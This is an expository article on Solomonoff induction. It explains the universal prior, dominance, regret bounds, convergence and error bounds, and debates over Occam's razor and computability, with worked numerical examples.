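# What Solomonoff induction's convergence theorems guarantee and what they leave open

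## Background: predicting a sequence by averaging over all programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue when the process generating it is unknown. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The method gives a starting weight to every process that a computer could simulate, with more weight for those with shorter descriptions. It then predicts by taking the weighted average of all their predictions. As symbols arrive, processes that gave them low probability lose weight. No computer can carry out the method exactly. It is important because of a theorem showing that if some computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities and the total expected error over all time is finite.

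### The prediction problem

A predictor receives symbols one at a time from an unknown source. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference can take this form. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows how to put classification in this form by writing the examples and their labels as a sequence, followed by the new example. The next symbol to predict is then the new example's label.

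For simplicity, let the symbols be 0 and 1. A probability assignment ρ gives each finite string x a number ρ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. It is a *measure* if the empty string has probability 1 and every string's probability splits exactly between its two continuations:

ρ(x) = ρ(x0) + ρ(x1)

The *true measure*, μ, is the one that generates the sequence. A *semimeasure*, ρ, satisfies weaker conditions than a measure. The empty string may have probability below 1, and ρ(x) may exceed ρ(x0) + ρ(x1). One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence stops after x. For example, if a source emits 1 with probability 1/2, emits 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise stops, the missing probability at the first step is 1/4.

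Either kind of assignment yields predictions by division. The probability that the next symbol is a, after the string x, is

ρ(a|x) = ρ(xa) / ρ(x)

Suppose a predictor allows for two sources, one that always emits 1 and one that tosses a fair coin, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Its probability for 111 is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/8 = 9/16. For 1111 it is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/16 = 17/32. So after three 1s it predicts a fourth with probability (17/32) / (9/16) = 17/18. This division is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of the "always 1" source from 1/2 to 8/9 after three 1s. If the next symbol were a 0, that source's weight would fall to 0, and every later prediction would be 1/2. Solomonoff induction is the same calculation with infinitely many sources in the average.

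### Random programs and the universal prior

To include every computable source, Solomonoff used the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, describes a machine with three tapes. It reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction, and does its scratch work on a third tape where it can move both ways. Because it can't go back over its output, reading more input can only lengthen what it has already printed. Such machines are called monotone. A universal monotone machine can imitate any other monotone machine. The first part of its input encodes the machine to imitate, and the rest is that machine's input. Solomonoff induction uses one fixed universal monotone machine, called the *reference machine*.

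Now feed the reference machine with fair coin flips, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. "Minimal" means that no shorter beginning of p already makes the machine print x. Without this condition the sum would count the same coin flips many times, because every extension of a successful program is also successful. On a toy machine where just two minimal programs led to x, one of 3 bits and one of 5, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32.

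Hutter gets the same quantity by counting what fraction of the 2^l possible inputs of length l produce an output that begins with x. This fraction never decreases as l grows, and its limit is M(x).

Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short programs receive far more probability than other strings of the same length. For example, a very short program can print a million 1s, but no program much shorter than a million bits can print a patternless string of that length. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contrasts this with choosing each symbol by a coin flip, which makes every history of a given length equally likely, so past symbols give no information about future ones. Choosing the program's bits by coin flips instead produces regular histories often enough for learning to be possible.

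### Complexity and the universal mixture

A second way to define the same predictor starts from a measure of simplicity. The *prefix complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine print x and halt, where the machine is set up so that no valid program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, this restriction ensures that the values 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most 1 over all strings, so they can serve as weights.

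A probability distribution μ also has a complexity, K(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ, for instance by printing its position in a fixed list. Specifying a fair coin takes only a few bits, while specifying a coin whose bias has a thousand patternless decimal digits takes about 3,300. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, although that constant can matter a good deal in practice.

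K is not computable. Zvonkin and Levin proved this for Andrei Kolmogorov's original version of complexity in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970), and it holds for K as well. One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all the short programs for longer and longer and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program eventually reaches K(x), but no one can tell when it has.

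The *universal mixture* ξ uses these complexities as weights:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program produces estimates of ν(x) that never decrease and converge to the true value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes explicit that the weights attach to positions in a list of these semimeasures. Position i has weight 2^(−K(i)), and if a semimeasure occurs at several positions, its total weight is the sum of the weights at those positions.

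M comes from random programs and ξ from an explicit average over hypotheses, so it is not obvious that they have much to do with each other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a short argument that connects them. Any input that gets output from the reference machine consists of a code for some machine i followed by a program for that machine. Group the terms of M(x) by i, and the sum becomes

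M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of code i) · λ_i(x)

where λ_i(x) is the probability that machine i, running on coin flips, prints something that begins with x. By a theorem of Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, these λ_i are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, apart from a technicality about the empty string. So M is already a weighted average over the same class as ξ. Only the weights differ.

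"Equivalent" therefore has two meanings here. For a fixed reference machine and fixed weights, M(x) and ξ(x) are within a constant factor of each other across all strings x. Wood and colleagues also prove something stronger: as the machine and the weights vary, the two constructions produce exactly the same collection of priors, again leaving the empty string aside. A given M and a given ξ can still make different predictions, because a prediction is a ratio of two values and the factor between M and ξ can vary within its bounds from one string to the next. The convergence theorem applies to both because its proof relies only on dominance, meaning that the prior gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that μ gives it.

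In the general form that *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) credits to Levin, his theorem holds for any computable random input, not just fair coin flips, that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Without fair coins, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone, yet the same class of priors results. This bears on the popular reading that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains why the predictor succeeds and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. This seems right for convergence itself, but the weights still affect the bound on the total error, which grows with K(μ).

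### Why the average includes semimeasures

In 1964, Solomonoff considered an average over computable measures alone. This would seem more natural, but no program can list the computable measures. Sterkenburg explains why using functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that returns an answer on all inputs, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list may also contain programs that run forever on some inputs, the contradiction goes away, because f_n(n) may have no value to add 1 to. A program can produce this larger list by going through all programs.

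Levin made the corresponding change for probabilities by allowing values that a program can only approach from below and allowing probabilities to sum to less than one. His 1971 dissertation, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), constructs a universal member of this larger class. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* states that the motive for the change was to obtain a universal element, which the class of computable measures lacks, and not a need for more general hypotheses.

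The drawback is that M is itself a semimeasure and loses some probability at every step. Wood and colleagues trace this loss to programs that stop after printing x. For any program that prints x and continues, a slightly longer one runs it until it has printed n symbols, where n is the length of x, and then stops. These truncated programs account for at least a fraction c · 2^(−K(n)) of M(x), where c is a positive constant.

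Sterkenburg doubts that using Levin's class is worthwhile. An average over only the computable measures would also converge to every computable μ, and it would be a proper measure, so anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor could use it instead. Hutter defends Levin's class on the grounds that ξ is then lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it averages over, whereas the average over computable measures is "completely incomputable".

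Normalisation corrects for the missing probability by rescaling M's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. This leaves the ratio of M(x1) to M(x0) unchanged. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the normalised prior is never smaller than M, so it keeps dominance and predicts just as well, but it can no longer be approximated from below.

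### Approximable in the limit, but not computable

In principle, we can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a total each time a new minimal program p finishes printing x. The total increases towards M(x).

Predictions are harder to approximate because M(a|x) is a ratio of two such totals. The estimates of both totals keep rising, so their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure approximates these predictions from below. The predictions are only *limit computable*, meaning that some algorithm's successive answers converge to the right value, but nobody running it knows how close the current answer is.

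The proof that M cannot be computable goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, an algorithm can generate a sequence by computing, at each step, the probability the predictor gives to 1, and then choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. Because an algorithm generates this sequence, it counts as a computable source, and the correct prediction gives each actual next symbol probability 1, while the predictor never gives it more than 1/2.

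Leike and Hutter apply the argument to M. If M were computable, the sequence built against it would be computable too. By construction, M would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. But dominance requires that probability to stay above some fixed positive number, since the true measure gives those symbols probability 1. This is a contradiction, so M is not computable.

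Anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if the stopping rule is computable, so is the resulting predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which it fails. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this to object to a common defence of the theory. Defenders cite convergence as the reason to trust the method, and they answer the complaint that it is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation converges for every computable source. An approximation might still predict well on some smaller class of sources, but that would need a separate proof.

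### The central theorem and its assumption

Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 but acknowledged in his paper's abstract that it had few rigorous results. Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey supplied the class of semimeasures and its universal element, and Solomonoff published the error bound in 1978. According to the theorem, if the sequence is drawn from a computable measure μ, then with μ-probability 1 M's predictions for the next symbol converge to those of μ. The expected squared difference between the two predictions, summed over all time, is at most a constant proportional to K(μ).

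The only condition on the source is that μ be computable. The symbols need not be independent, the source may change its behaviour over time, and the predictor needs no advance information about which μ generates the sequence. Coins with a computable bias qualify, as do the digits of π and any weather simulation that runs on a computer with access to random bits.

Hutter and Sterkenburg disagree about how much the condition excludes. Hutter considers it very mild, because discovering a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any procedure can. Sterkenburg replies that the condition is still a substantive assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate. The condition does exclude some sequences. For example, applying Putnam's construction to M, by always choosing a symbol to which M gives probability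 at most 1/2, produces a well-defined sequence that no program can generate and on which M's predictions never improve.

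## Dominance: why no computable source is ruled out

The proof that the predictions converge needs only one fact about the prior: it never falls too far below the true measure. For every computable μ and every finite string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

This property is called *dominance*. It holds for ξ because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms w(ν)ν(x), one for each lower semicomputable semimeasure ν. One of these terms is w(μ)μ(x), so the sum is at least that large. M(x) is a weighted sum over the same semimeasures with different weights, so M has the property too.

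The inequality is strong because w(μ) does not depend on x, so the same fraction holds whether x has three symbols or three billion. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) start from dominance. They state that some lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all the others, and define M as one of these. They introduce random programs afterwards, as a way to construct such a semimeasure.

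Dividing both sides by ξ(x) gives w(μ)μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 1. The left-hand side is μ's posterior weight, its share of the mixture after x has arrived, so it can't exceed 1. Each new symbol multiplies this weight by the probability μ assigned to the symbol, divided by the probability ξ assigned to it. So whenever μ predicts better than the mixture, μ's share grows and the mixture's next prediction moves closer to μ's. A source that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 can assign the whole sequence at most 1,024 times the probability that the mixture does, because at that point its share would be 1.

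Dominance also covers some sources that are not computable. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003) points out that it extends to any finite weighted average of sources in the class. Suppose a single toss of a coin with an incomputable bias r determines which of two different computable sources, A or B, runs forever. The true measure μ is rA + (1 − r)B, which no program can compute. But ξ(x) is at least w(A)A(x) + w(B)B(x), which is at least μ(x) times the smaller of w(A) and w(B).

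### A guarantee for every sequence

Dominance has a consequence that requires no assumption about where the data come from. It concerns *log loss*, which charges a predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. A symbol predicted with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one predicted with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one predicted with certainty costs nothing. Since the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add up, and a predictor ρ has a total loss of −log₂ ρ(x) on the string x. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

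−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

Here μ can be any computable predictor, not just the true measure, and x can be any string, even one an opponent has chosen. Sterkenburg states the result as a bound on *regret*, the extra loss of one predictor compared with another. The regret of ξ relative to any computable predictor never exceeds that predictor's complexity in bits.

Suppose a predictor's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and on some sequence the predictor always gives the actual next symbol a probability of 0.9. It loses about 0.152 bits per symbol, or 152,003 bits over a million symbols. The mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more, which brings its total to at most 153,003 bits, or about 0.153 per symbol. A predictor that always gave the actual next symbol a probability of 0.5 would lose a million bits.

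The same bound is much less useful over the first 1,000 symbols. The competitor loses 152 bits, so the bound allows ξ to lose 1,152, more than the 1,000 lost by coin tossing. This bound guarantees that ξ does better than the coin only after about 1,180 symbols. But the inequality holds for all computable predictors at once, including the fair coin. If the coin's shortest program has 10 bits, ξ can lose at most 1,010 bits on the first 1,000 symbols. The lowest of these bounds applies at every length, even if we don't know which predictor it comes from.

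The guarantee limits the total loss but does little to limit the loss at any single step. Sterkenburg notes that it does not ensure that ξ's probabilities for the actual symbols tend to 1 whenever some computable predictor's do. If that predictor's losses shrink slowly enough to add up to infinity, ξ could do slightly better than the predictor for a long stretch, lose the whole advantage at one step, and repeat this forever without breaking the bound.

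### Weaker relations between predictor and source

Dominance is the strongest of several relations that a predictor ρ can have to a source μ. These relations can all be compared using the likelihood ratio ρ(x)/μ(x).

One way to picture the ratio is as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 unit and at each step spreads all of it over the possible next symbols in proportion to ρ's predictions, at odds that are fair if μ generates the data. After x, the capital is ρ(x)/μ(x). On average it can't grow, since

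Σ μ(a|x) · ρ(xa)/μ(xa) = Σ ρ(xa)/μ(x) ≤ ρ(x)/μ(x)

where the sums run over the symbols a that μ allows next. Probabilists call such a process a supermartingale, or a martingale if the two sides are equal. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, a supermartingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. So the relations differ in whether the ratio can sink to zero and how fast. If ρ dominates μ, the gambler always keeps at least a fixed fraction of the starting capital.

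*Absolute continuity* of μ with respect to ρ means that every event with ρ-probability 0 also has μ-probability 0, including events about the whole infinite sequence. Equivalently, with μ-probability 1, the ratio does not tend to 0. Hutter calls dominance "a strong form of absolute continuity", and a simple example has absolute continuity without dominance. Let ρ be a fair coin, and let μ emit 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, then behave like a fair coin. On a string of n 1s the ratio is (3/4)^n, which tends to 0, so no positive constant bounds it from below and ρ does not dominate μ. But a sequence drawn from μ contains a 0 with probability 1, and after that 0 both measures assign the same probabilities to later symbols, so the ratio stops changing. For example, if the first 0 comes after ten 1s, the ratio stays at about 0.08.

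*Weak dominance* lets the ratio go to zero, but only more slowly than exponentially. With μ-probability 1, its logarithm divided by n must tend to 0. The total extra loss may then grow without limit, but the extra loss per symbol vanishes. Laplace's rule is an example. After n symbols of which n₁ were 1s, it predicts another 1 with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter gives its probability for a string with n₁ 1s and n₀ 0s as n₁! n₀!/(n + 1)!, which equals 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of strings with the same counts. A coin of fixed bias makes all those strings equally probable, so each has probability at most 1 divided by their number. The ratio is therefore at least 1/(n + 1), whatever the bias, and the extra loss after a million tosses is at most 20 bits. Absolute continuity fails, because Laplace's rule amounts to drawing the bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and so gives probability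 0 to any particular long-run frequency, including the one that the coin will almost surely have.

Laplace's rule is computable, so M dominates it and performs as well up to a constant. M therefore weakly dominates a coin with an incomputable bias r, but doesn't dominate it. This case differs from the single toss between A and B because every toss depends on r, and the predictor needs more and more of r's digits.

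The weakest relation requires only that ρ give positive probability to every finite string that has positive probability under μ. Suppose the source μ is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 2/3, and the predictor ρ always gives 1 a probability of 1/3. This predictor meets the requirement, but each 1 halves the ratio of ρ's probability to μ's, and each 0 doubles it. Since 1s are twice as common as 0s, the predictor's log loss exceeds that of μ by an average of a third of a bit per symbol, however long the sequence.

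| Relation | What the likelihood ratio must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Stay above one positive constant on every string | ξ and any computable source |
| Absolute continuity | Not tend to 0, with μ-probability 1 | Fair coin, and a source that favours 1 until the first 0 |
| Weak dominance | Shrink more slowly than exponentially, if at all, with μ-probability 1 | Laplace's rule and a coin of any fixed bias |
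| Positive probability | Stay above 0 at every step | Coin with bias 1/3 and coin with bias 2/3 |

The terms vary between authors. When Sterkenburg proves that mixtures converge, "dominated" means absolute continuity, which is already enough for convergence.

### What Occam's razor contributes

The proof of dominance does not depend on w(μ) being 2^(−K(μ)). It works for any positive weights that sum to at most 1, which leaves open whether the theory supports Occam's razor at all.

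Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The argument is that the predictors M, one for each choice of reference machine, favour continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible, and that they also converge to the truth in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg's objection relies on the result of Wood and colleagues that these predictors are the same as the mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures with lower semicomputable weights. Having the "simplicity preference" then means assuming that the source is lower semicomputable, and "essentially every case" means every case where that assumption is true. So the argument shows that predictors that assume a lower semicomputable source succeed if the source is lower semicomputable. A mixture over any countable class of sources,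 with any positive weights, likewise succeeds if the source is in its class. Sterkenburg adds that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any given finite sequence as simple as one likes. One can also read any weights as code lengths by assigning −log₂ w(ν) bits to ν, so every prior favours simplicity in some language.

The reply is that the weights determine the price of learning. With other weights, the regret bound is −log₂ w(μ) instead of K(μ), and because the weights can't sum to more than 1, no choice is generous to every source. Hutter argues that 2^(−K) is the best compromise. Let v be any lower semicomputable weights. Then, for some constant c that does not depend on μ or v,

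K(μ) ≤ −log₂ v(μ) + K(v) + c

The reason is that anyone who knows v can construct a code in which the code word for μ has about −log₂ v(μ) bits, so a program for v followed by this code word specifies μ. Replacing v by 2^(−K) therefore raises the bound by at most K(v) + c bits for any source, and it lowers the bound a great deal for some. For instance, if v gives the source at position i of the list a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the source at position 2^1000 has a bound of about 2,000 bits, even though a very short program can specify the number 2^1000. Hutter also cites a counting argument that for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

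Hutter's 2003 paper acknowledges the limits of this reply. The reply compares 2^(−K) only with weights that have short programs, which already applies Occam's razor to the choice of weights, so the paper calls it a "bootstrap argument". The best weights are also not unique. Giving ξ itself a fixed positive weight and every other semimeasure a weight of zero produces a "mixture" of one hypothesis that still dominates everything ξ dominates. Any two sets of positive weights lead to the same mixture up to a constant factor, but that factor may be enormous.

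Within these limits, the bound makes 2^(−K) a sensible default for someone with no better weights. It is a weak argument against using weights based on real knowledge of the domain. If those weights take 10,000 bits to write down, the simplicity weights could do worse by about 10,000 bits and still satisfy the inequality. The bound also gives no reason to believe that simple sources are more common in the world.

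### The sequence built to defeat a predictor

An obvious test of dominance is to design a sequence against the predictor. Putnam's construction does this by always writing a symbol the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step.

The construction is easy to carry out by hand against Laplace's rule. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, and if ties go to 1, the first symbol is 1. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the pattern repeats. A tiny program can print the resulting sequence, 101010…, and ξ soon learns it. In general, a program for a computable predictor p, plus a few lines that carry out the construction, generates the sequence that defeats p. The total loss of ξ on that sequence is therefore at most K(p) plus a constant, while the total loss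 of p is infinite.

The construction also works against M, but no program can print the resulting sequence. If one could, dominance would keep M(x) above a fixed positive number, yet the construction at least halves M(x) with each symbol. Anyone who tries to generate the sequence cannot determine the next symbol, because they cannot tell whether the approximations to M's prediction will cross 1/2 again.

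Sterkenburg uses a variant of the construction to give a short proof of Leike and Hutter's result that no procedure approximates M's predictions from below. If one did, we could generate a computable sequence by writing 1s until the approximation shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then writing a 0 and repeating. The approximation must eventually show this because M learns the sequence of all 1s. M would then lose more than 1 bit at each of infinitely many 0s, which contradicts dominance.

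Every computable predictor also does badly on the sequence that defeats M. If x is the first n symbols of that sequence, M(x) is at most 2^(−n), and by dominance ν(x) is at most M(x) divided by a constant for any computable predictor ν. So ν can't save more than a fixed number of bits compared with tossing a fair coin, however long the sequence gets. M also dominates the fair coin, so its own loss stays within a constant of n bits.

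This fits Sterkenburg's 2016 suggestion that computability is more plausible as a limit on the predictors people can build than as a limit on nature. On that reading, the central result is the regret bound, which guarantees that M does almost as well on any sequence as any method that anyone could run. But nobody could run M, an objection that Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter presses. Allowing more powerful predictors doesn't help. If the class includes every predictor that is computable in the limit, as M is, then Putnam's construction applies again with an oracle for the halting problem, and no member of the class can match all the others. The same happens at every higher level of the hierarchy of incomputable functions.

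## The bound on total expected error

The regret bound holds on every sequence, but it compares only log losses. To show that ξ's predictions approach the true probabilities, we must assume that a computable measure μ generates the sequence. The total expected difference between ξ's predictions and μ's is then finite and has an upper bound determined by K(μ).

### Adding up the divergences

The proof measures the gap between two predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. After a history x, it is

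d(x) = Σ μ(a|x) ln [μ(a|x) / ξ(a|x)]

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols a. This is the average amount by which ξ's log loss on the next symbol exceeds μ's, in units where one bit counts as ln 2, or about 0.693. It is never negative. If μ gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and ξ gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.368.

Write d_t for the divergence at step t, and E for the average over sequences, weighted by their probability under μ. By definition, d_t is the expected value of the logarithm of μ's probability for the next symbol divided by ξ's. Adding these logarithms over n steps gives the logarithm of a product. By the chain rule, the product of a measure's successive predictions is its probability for the whole string, so

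E(d_1 + … + d_n) = E ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)]

where x is now the string of the first n symbols. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w(μ) = 2^K(μ) on every string. The right-hand side is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum:

Σ E d_t ≤ K(μ) ln 2

Hutter bases all his error estimates in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* on this inequality. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected sum of the divergences is at most 693, however long the sequence is. For M, the bound is the same up to an additive constant that does not depend on μ.

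### From divergence to squared error

Now let the symbols be 0 and 1, and let y and z be the probabilities that μ and ξ give to a 1. Pinsker's inequality states that

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − z)]

To prove the inequality, we fix y and subtract the left-hand side from the right. The difference is 0 at z = y, and its derivative with respect to z is (z − y)(1/[z(1 − z)] − 4). Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. For example, when y = 0.9 and z = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.32 and the right-hand side is 0.368.

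Because ξ is a semimeasure, it may give 0 a probability below 1 − z. This only increases the divergence, so the inequality still holds. Applying it at every step gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

Σ E(ξ's probability of 1 − μ's probability of 1)² ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) states the theorem for the normalised version of M and credits Péter Gács with extending it to M itself, where the constant is larger because M gives strings less probability.

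Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* handles larger alphabets by dividing the symbols into two groups, those to which μ gives a higher probability than ξ does and all the others, and treating each group as a single symbol. Merging symbols never increases the divergence. The squared differences over all the original symbols add up to at most 2(y − z)², where y and z are now the probabilities that μ and ξ give to the first group. So the squared error, summed over all symbols and all steps, is at most K(μ) ln 2, whatever the size of the alphabet.

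The proof also works when the likelihood ratio shrinks with time. Solomonoff notes that if a predictor gives every string of length n at least a fraction α(n) of its true probability, the expected total squared error over n steps is at most ½ ln(1/α(n)). For Laplace's rule and a coin of any bias, α(n) is 1/(n + 1), so the total over a million tosses is at most about 6.9. Since M dominates Laplace's rule, M's total on a coin with an incomputable bias grows no faster than logarithmically.

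### Why a finite total forces convergence

Squared errors can't be negative, so if their total were infinite with positive probability, its expected value would be infinite too, contradicting the bound. So with μ-probability 1, the total is finite on the sequence that occurs. If an infinite series has a finite sum, its terms must tend to 0, and therefore ξ's predictions converge to μ's.

If the total expected error is finite, a predictor almost surely makes errors of any given size only finitely often. An expected error that tends to 0 does not guarantee this. For example, a predictor that is wrong by 1/2 at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, has an expected error that tends to 0. But the probabilities 1/t add up to infinity, so it almost surely makes this mistake infinitely often.

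Errors at widely spaced steps can be much larger than 1/n without making the sum infinite, so Solomonoff's conclusion that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n doesn't follow.

"With probability 1" also allows exceptions, and some of them look like typical sequences. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a universal prior M, a computable μ and a sequence on which M's predictions do not converge to μ's, even though the sequence passes every test for randomness under μ that a program can carry out. The sequences on which convergence fails have total probability 0, so the theorem still holds. The paper leaves open whether every choice of M has such exceptions.

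Convergence of the difference is also weaker than convergence of the ratio. Hutter and Muchnik note that ξ's probability divided by μ's also tends to 1 for the symbol that actually occurs, but need not for the other symbols. In their example, μ gives 1 a probability of 1/(2n³) at step n, and with probability 0.45 the source never emits a 1. After n − 1 zeros, M gives 1 a probability of at least a constant times 1/n². Both probabilities tend to 0, so their difference does too, but M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

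### Sequences with no randomness

If a source produces one particular sequence with certainty, such as the digits of π, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses directly. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol to which ξ gives the highest probability. If the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, since another symbol was at least as probable. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves ξ(x), and right guesses never increase it. After m wrong guesses, ξ(x) is at most 2^(−m).

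But μ(x) = 1 for every beginning x of the sequence, so by dominance ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)). Hence m, the number of wrong guesses, is at most K(μ). If a 1,000-bit program specifies the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

The probability that ξ does not assign to the actual symbols also has a finite total, at most K(μ) ln 2, because 1 − u ≤ −ln u for any probability u. The squared-error bound alone does not imply this. If ξ assigned the wrong symbol a probability of 1/t at step t, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the probabilities would add up to infinity. If someone guessed at random according to those probabilities, the expected number of mistakes would be infinite. Hutter uses this kind of example to show that Solomonoff's 1978 bound alone doesn't settle how many mistakes a predictor makes.

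### Counting errors when the data are noisy

The number of wrong guesses is a poor measure of learning when the source is random, because even a predictor that knows μ guesses wrong half the time on a fair coin. Hutter therefore uses "number of errors" loosely to mean the number of steps at which the predictor's distance from μ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Each step where the predicted and true probabilities of a 1 differ by more than ε adds more than ε² to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps is at most K(μ) ln 2 / (2ε²). If K(μ) = 1,000, this bound is about 34,700 steps for ε = 0.1 and about 3.5 million for ε = 0.01.

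These figures are averages, and an average alone is a weak guide to a single run. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean with a probability of at most 1%, which would allow 3.5 million deviations of 0.1 in an unlucky run. Hutter and Muchnik prove something much stronger using the squared *Hellinger distance*,

h = Σ (√ξ(a|x) − √μ(a|x))²

Their proof introduces a third predictor, R, which gives each symbol a probability proportional to √(μ(a|x)ξ(a|x)). To turn these square roots into probabilities, R divides them by their sum, N. Expanding the squares in h shows that N ≤ 1 − h/2, which is at most e^(−h/2). Multiplying R's predictions along a string x, and writing H for the total of the distances h along it, gives

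R(x) ≥ √(μ(x)ξ(x)) · e^(H/2) ≥ μ(x) · √w(μ) · e^(H/2)

The second inequality is dominance. Now add up both sides over all strings of a given length. R's probabilities add up to at most 1, so

E e^(H/2) ≤ 1/√w(μ) = 2^(K(μ)/2)

This limits the average of an exponential in H, so large values of H must be very rare. By Markov's inequality, H exceeds K(μ) ln 2 + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For a source of 1,000 bits, H stays below 703 with probability at least 99%. Applying Markov's inequality to the mean of H would give a much weaker limit of 69,300 at the same probability.

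For a binary predictor whose probabilities add up to 1, a difference of more than 0.1 makes h larger than 0.01. So with a probability of at least 99%, the difference exceeds 0.1 at no more than about 70,200 steps. This is about twice the earlier figure of 34,700 because a difference of 0.1 guarantees a divergence of 0.02 but a Hellinger distance of only 0.01.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, say this result essentially cannot be improved, and they prove a weaker version for the KL divergence. For a source of 1,000 bits, their formula limits the total divergence to about 12,100 with 99% probability. The limit is looser because the divergence at a single step can be arbitrarily large, while h never exceeds 2. Their example is a mixture of a fair coin and a source that always emits 1. If the two have equal weights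 and the coin is the true source but lands on 1 ten times in a row, the mixture then gives 0 a probability of only 1/2,050, and every further 1 makes the divergence larger.

A predictor can't observe any of these errors, since they all depend on μ. Lattimore and colleagues construct upper limits on the current error that hold with high probability, but calculating them requires knowing the weight of μ. That weight is known if, for example, the class is finite and all its members have equal weights.

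### From predictions to decisions

When people use predictions to choose actions, the harm from a wrong probability depends on the decision. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. Taking the umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while taking sunglasses brings a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. A forecast of 0.3 therefore leads to the right choice when the true probability is 0.6, while a forecast of 0.12 leads to the wrong one when the true probability is 0.13.

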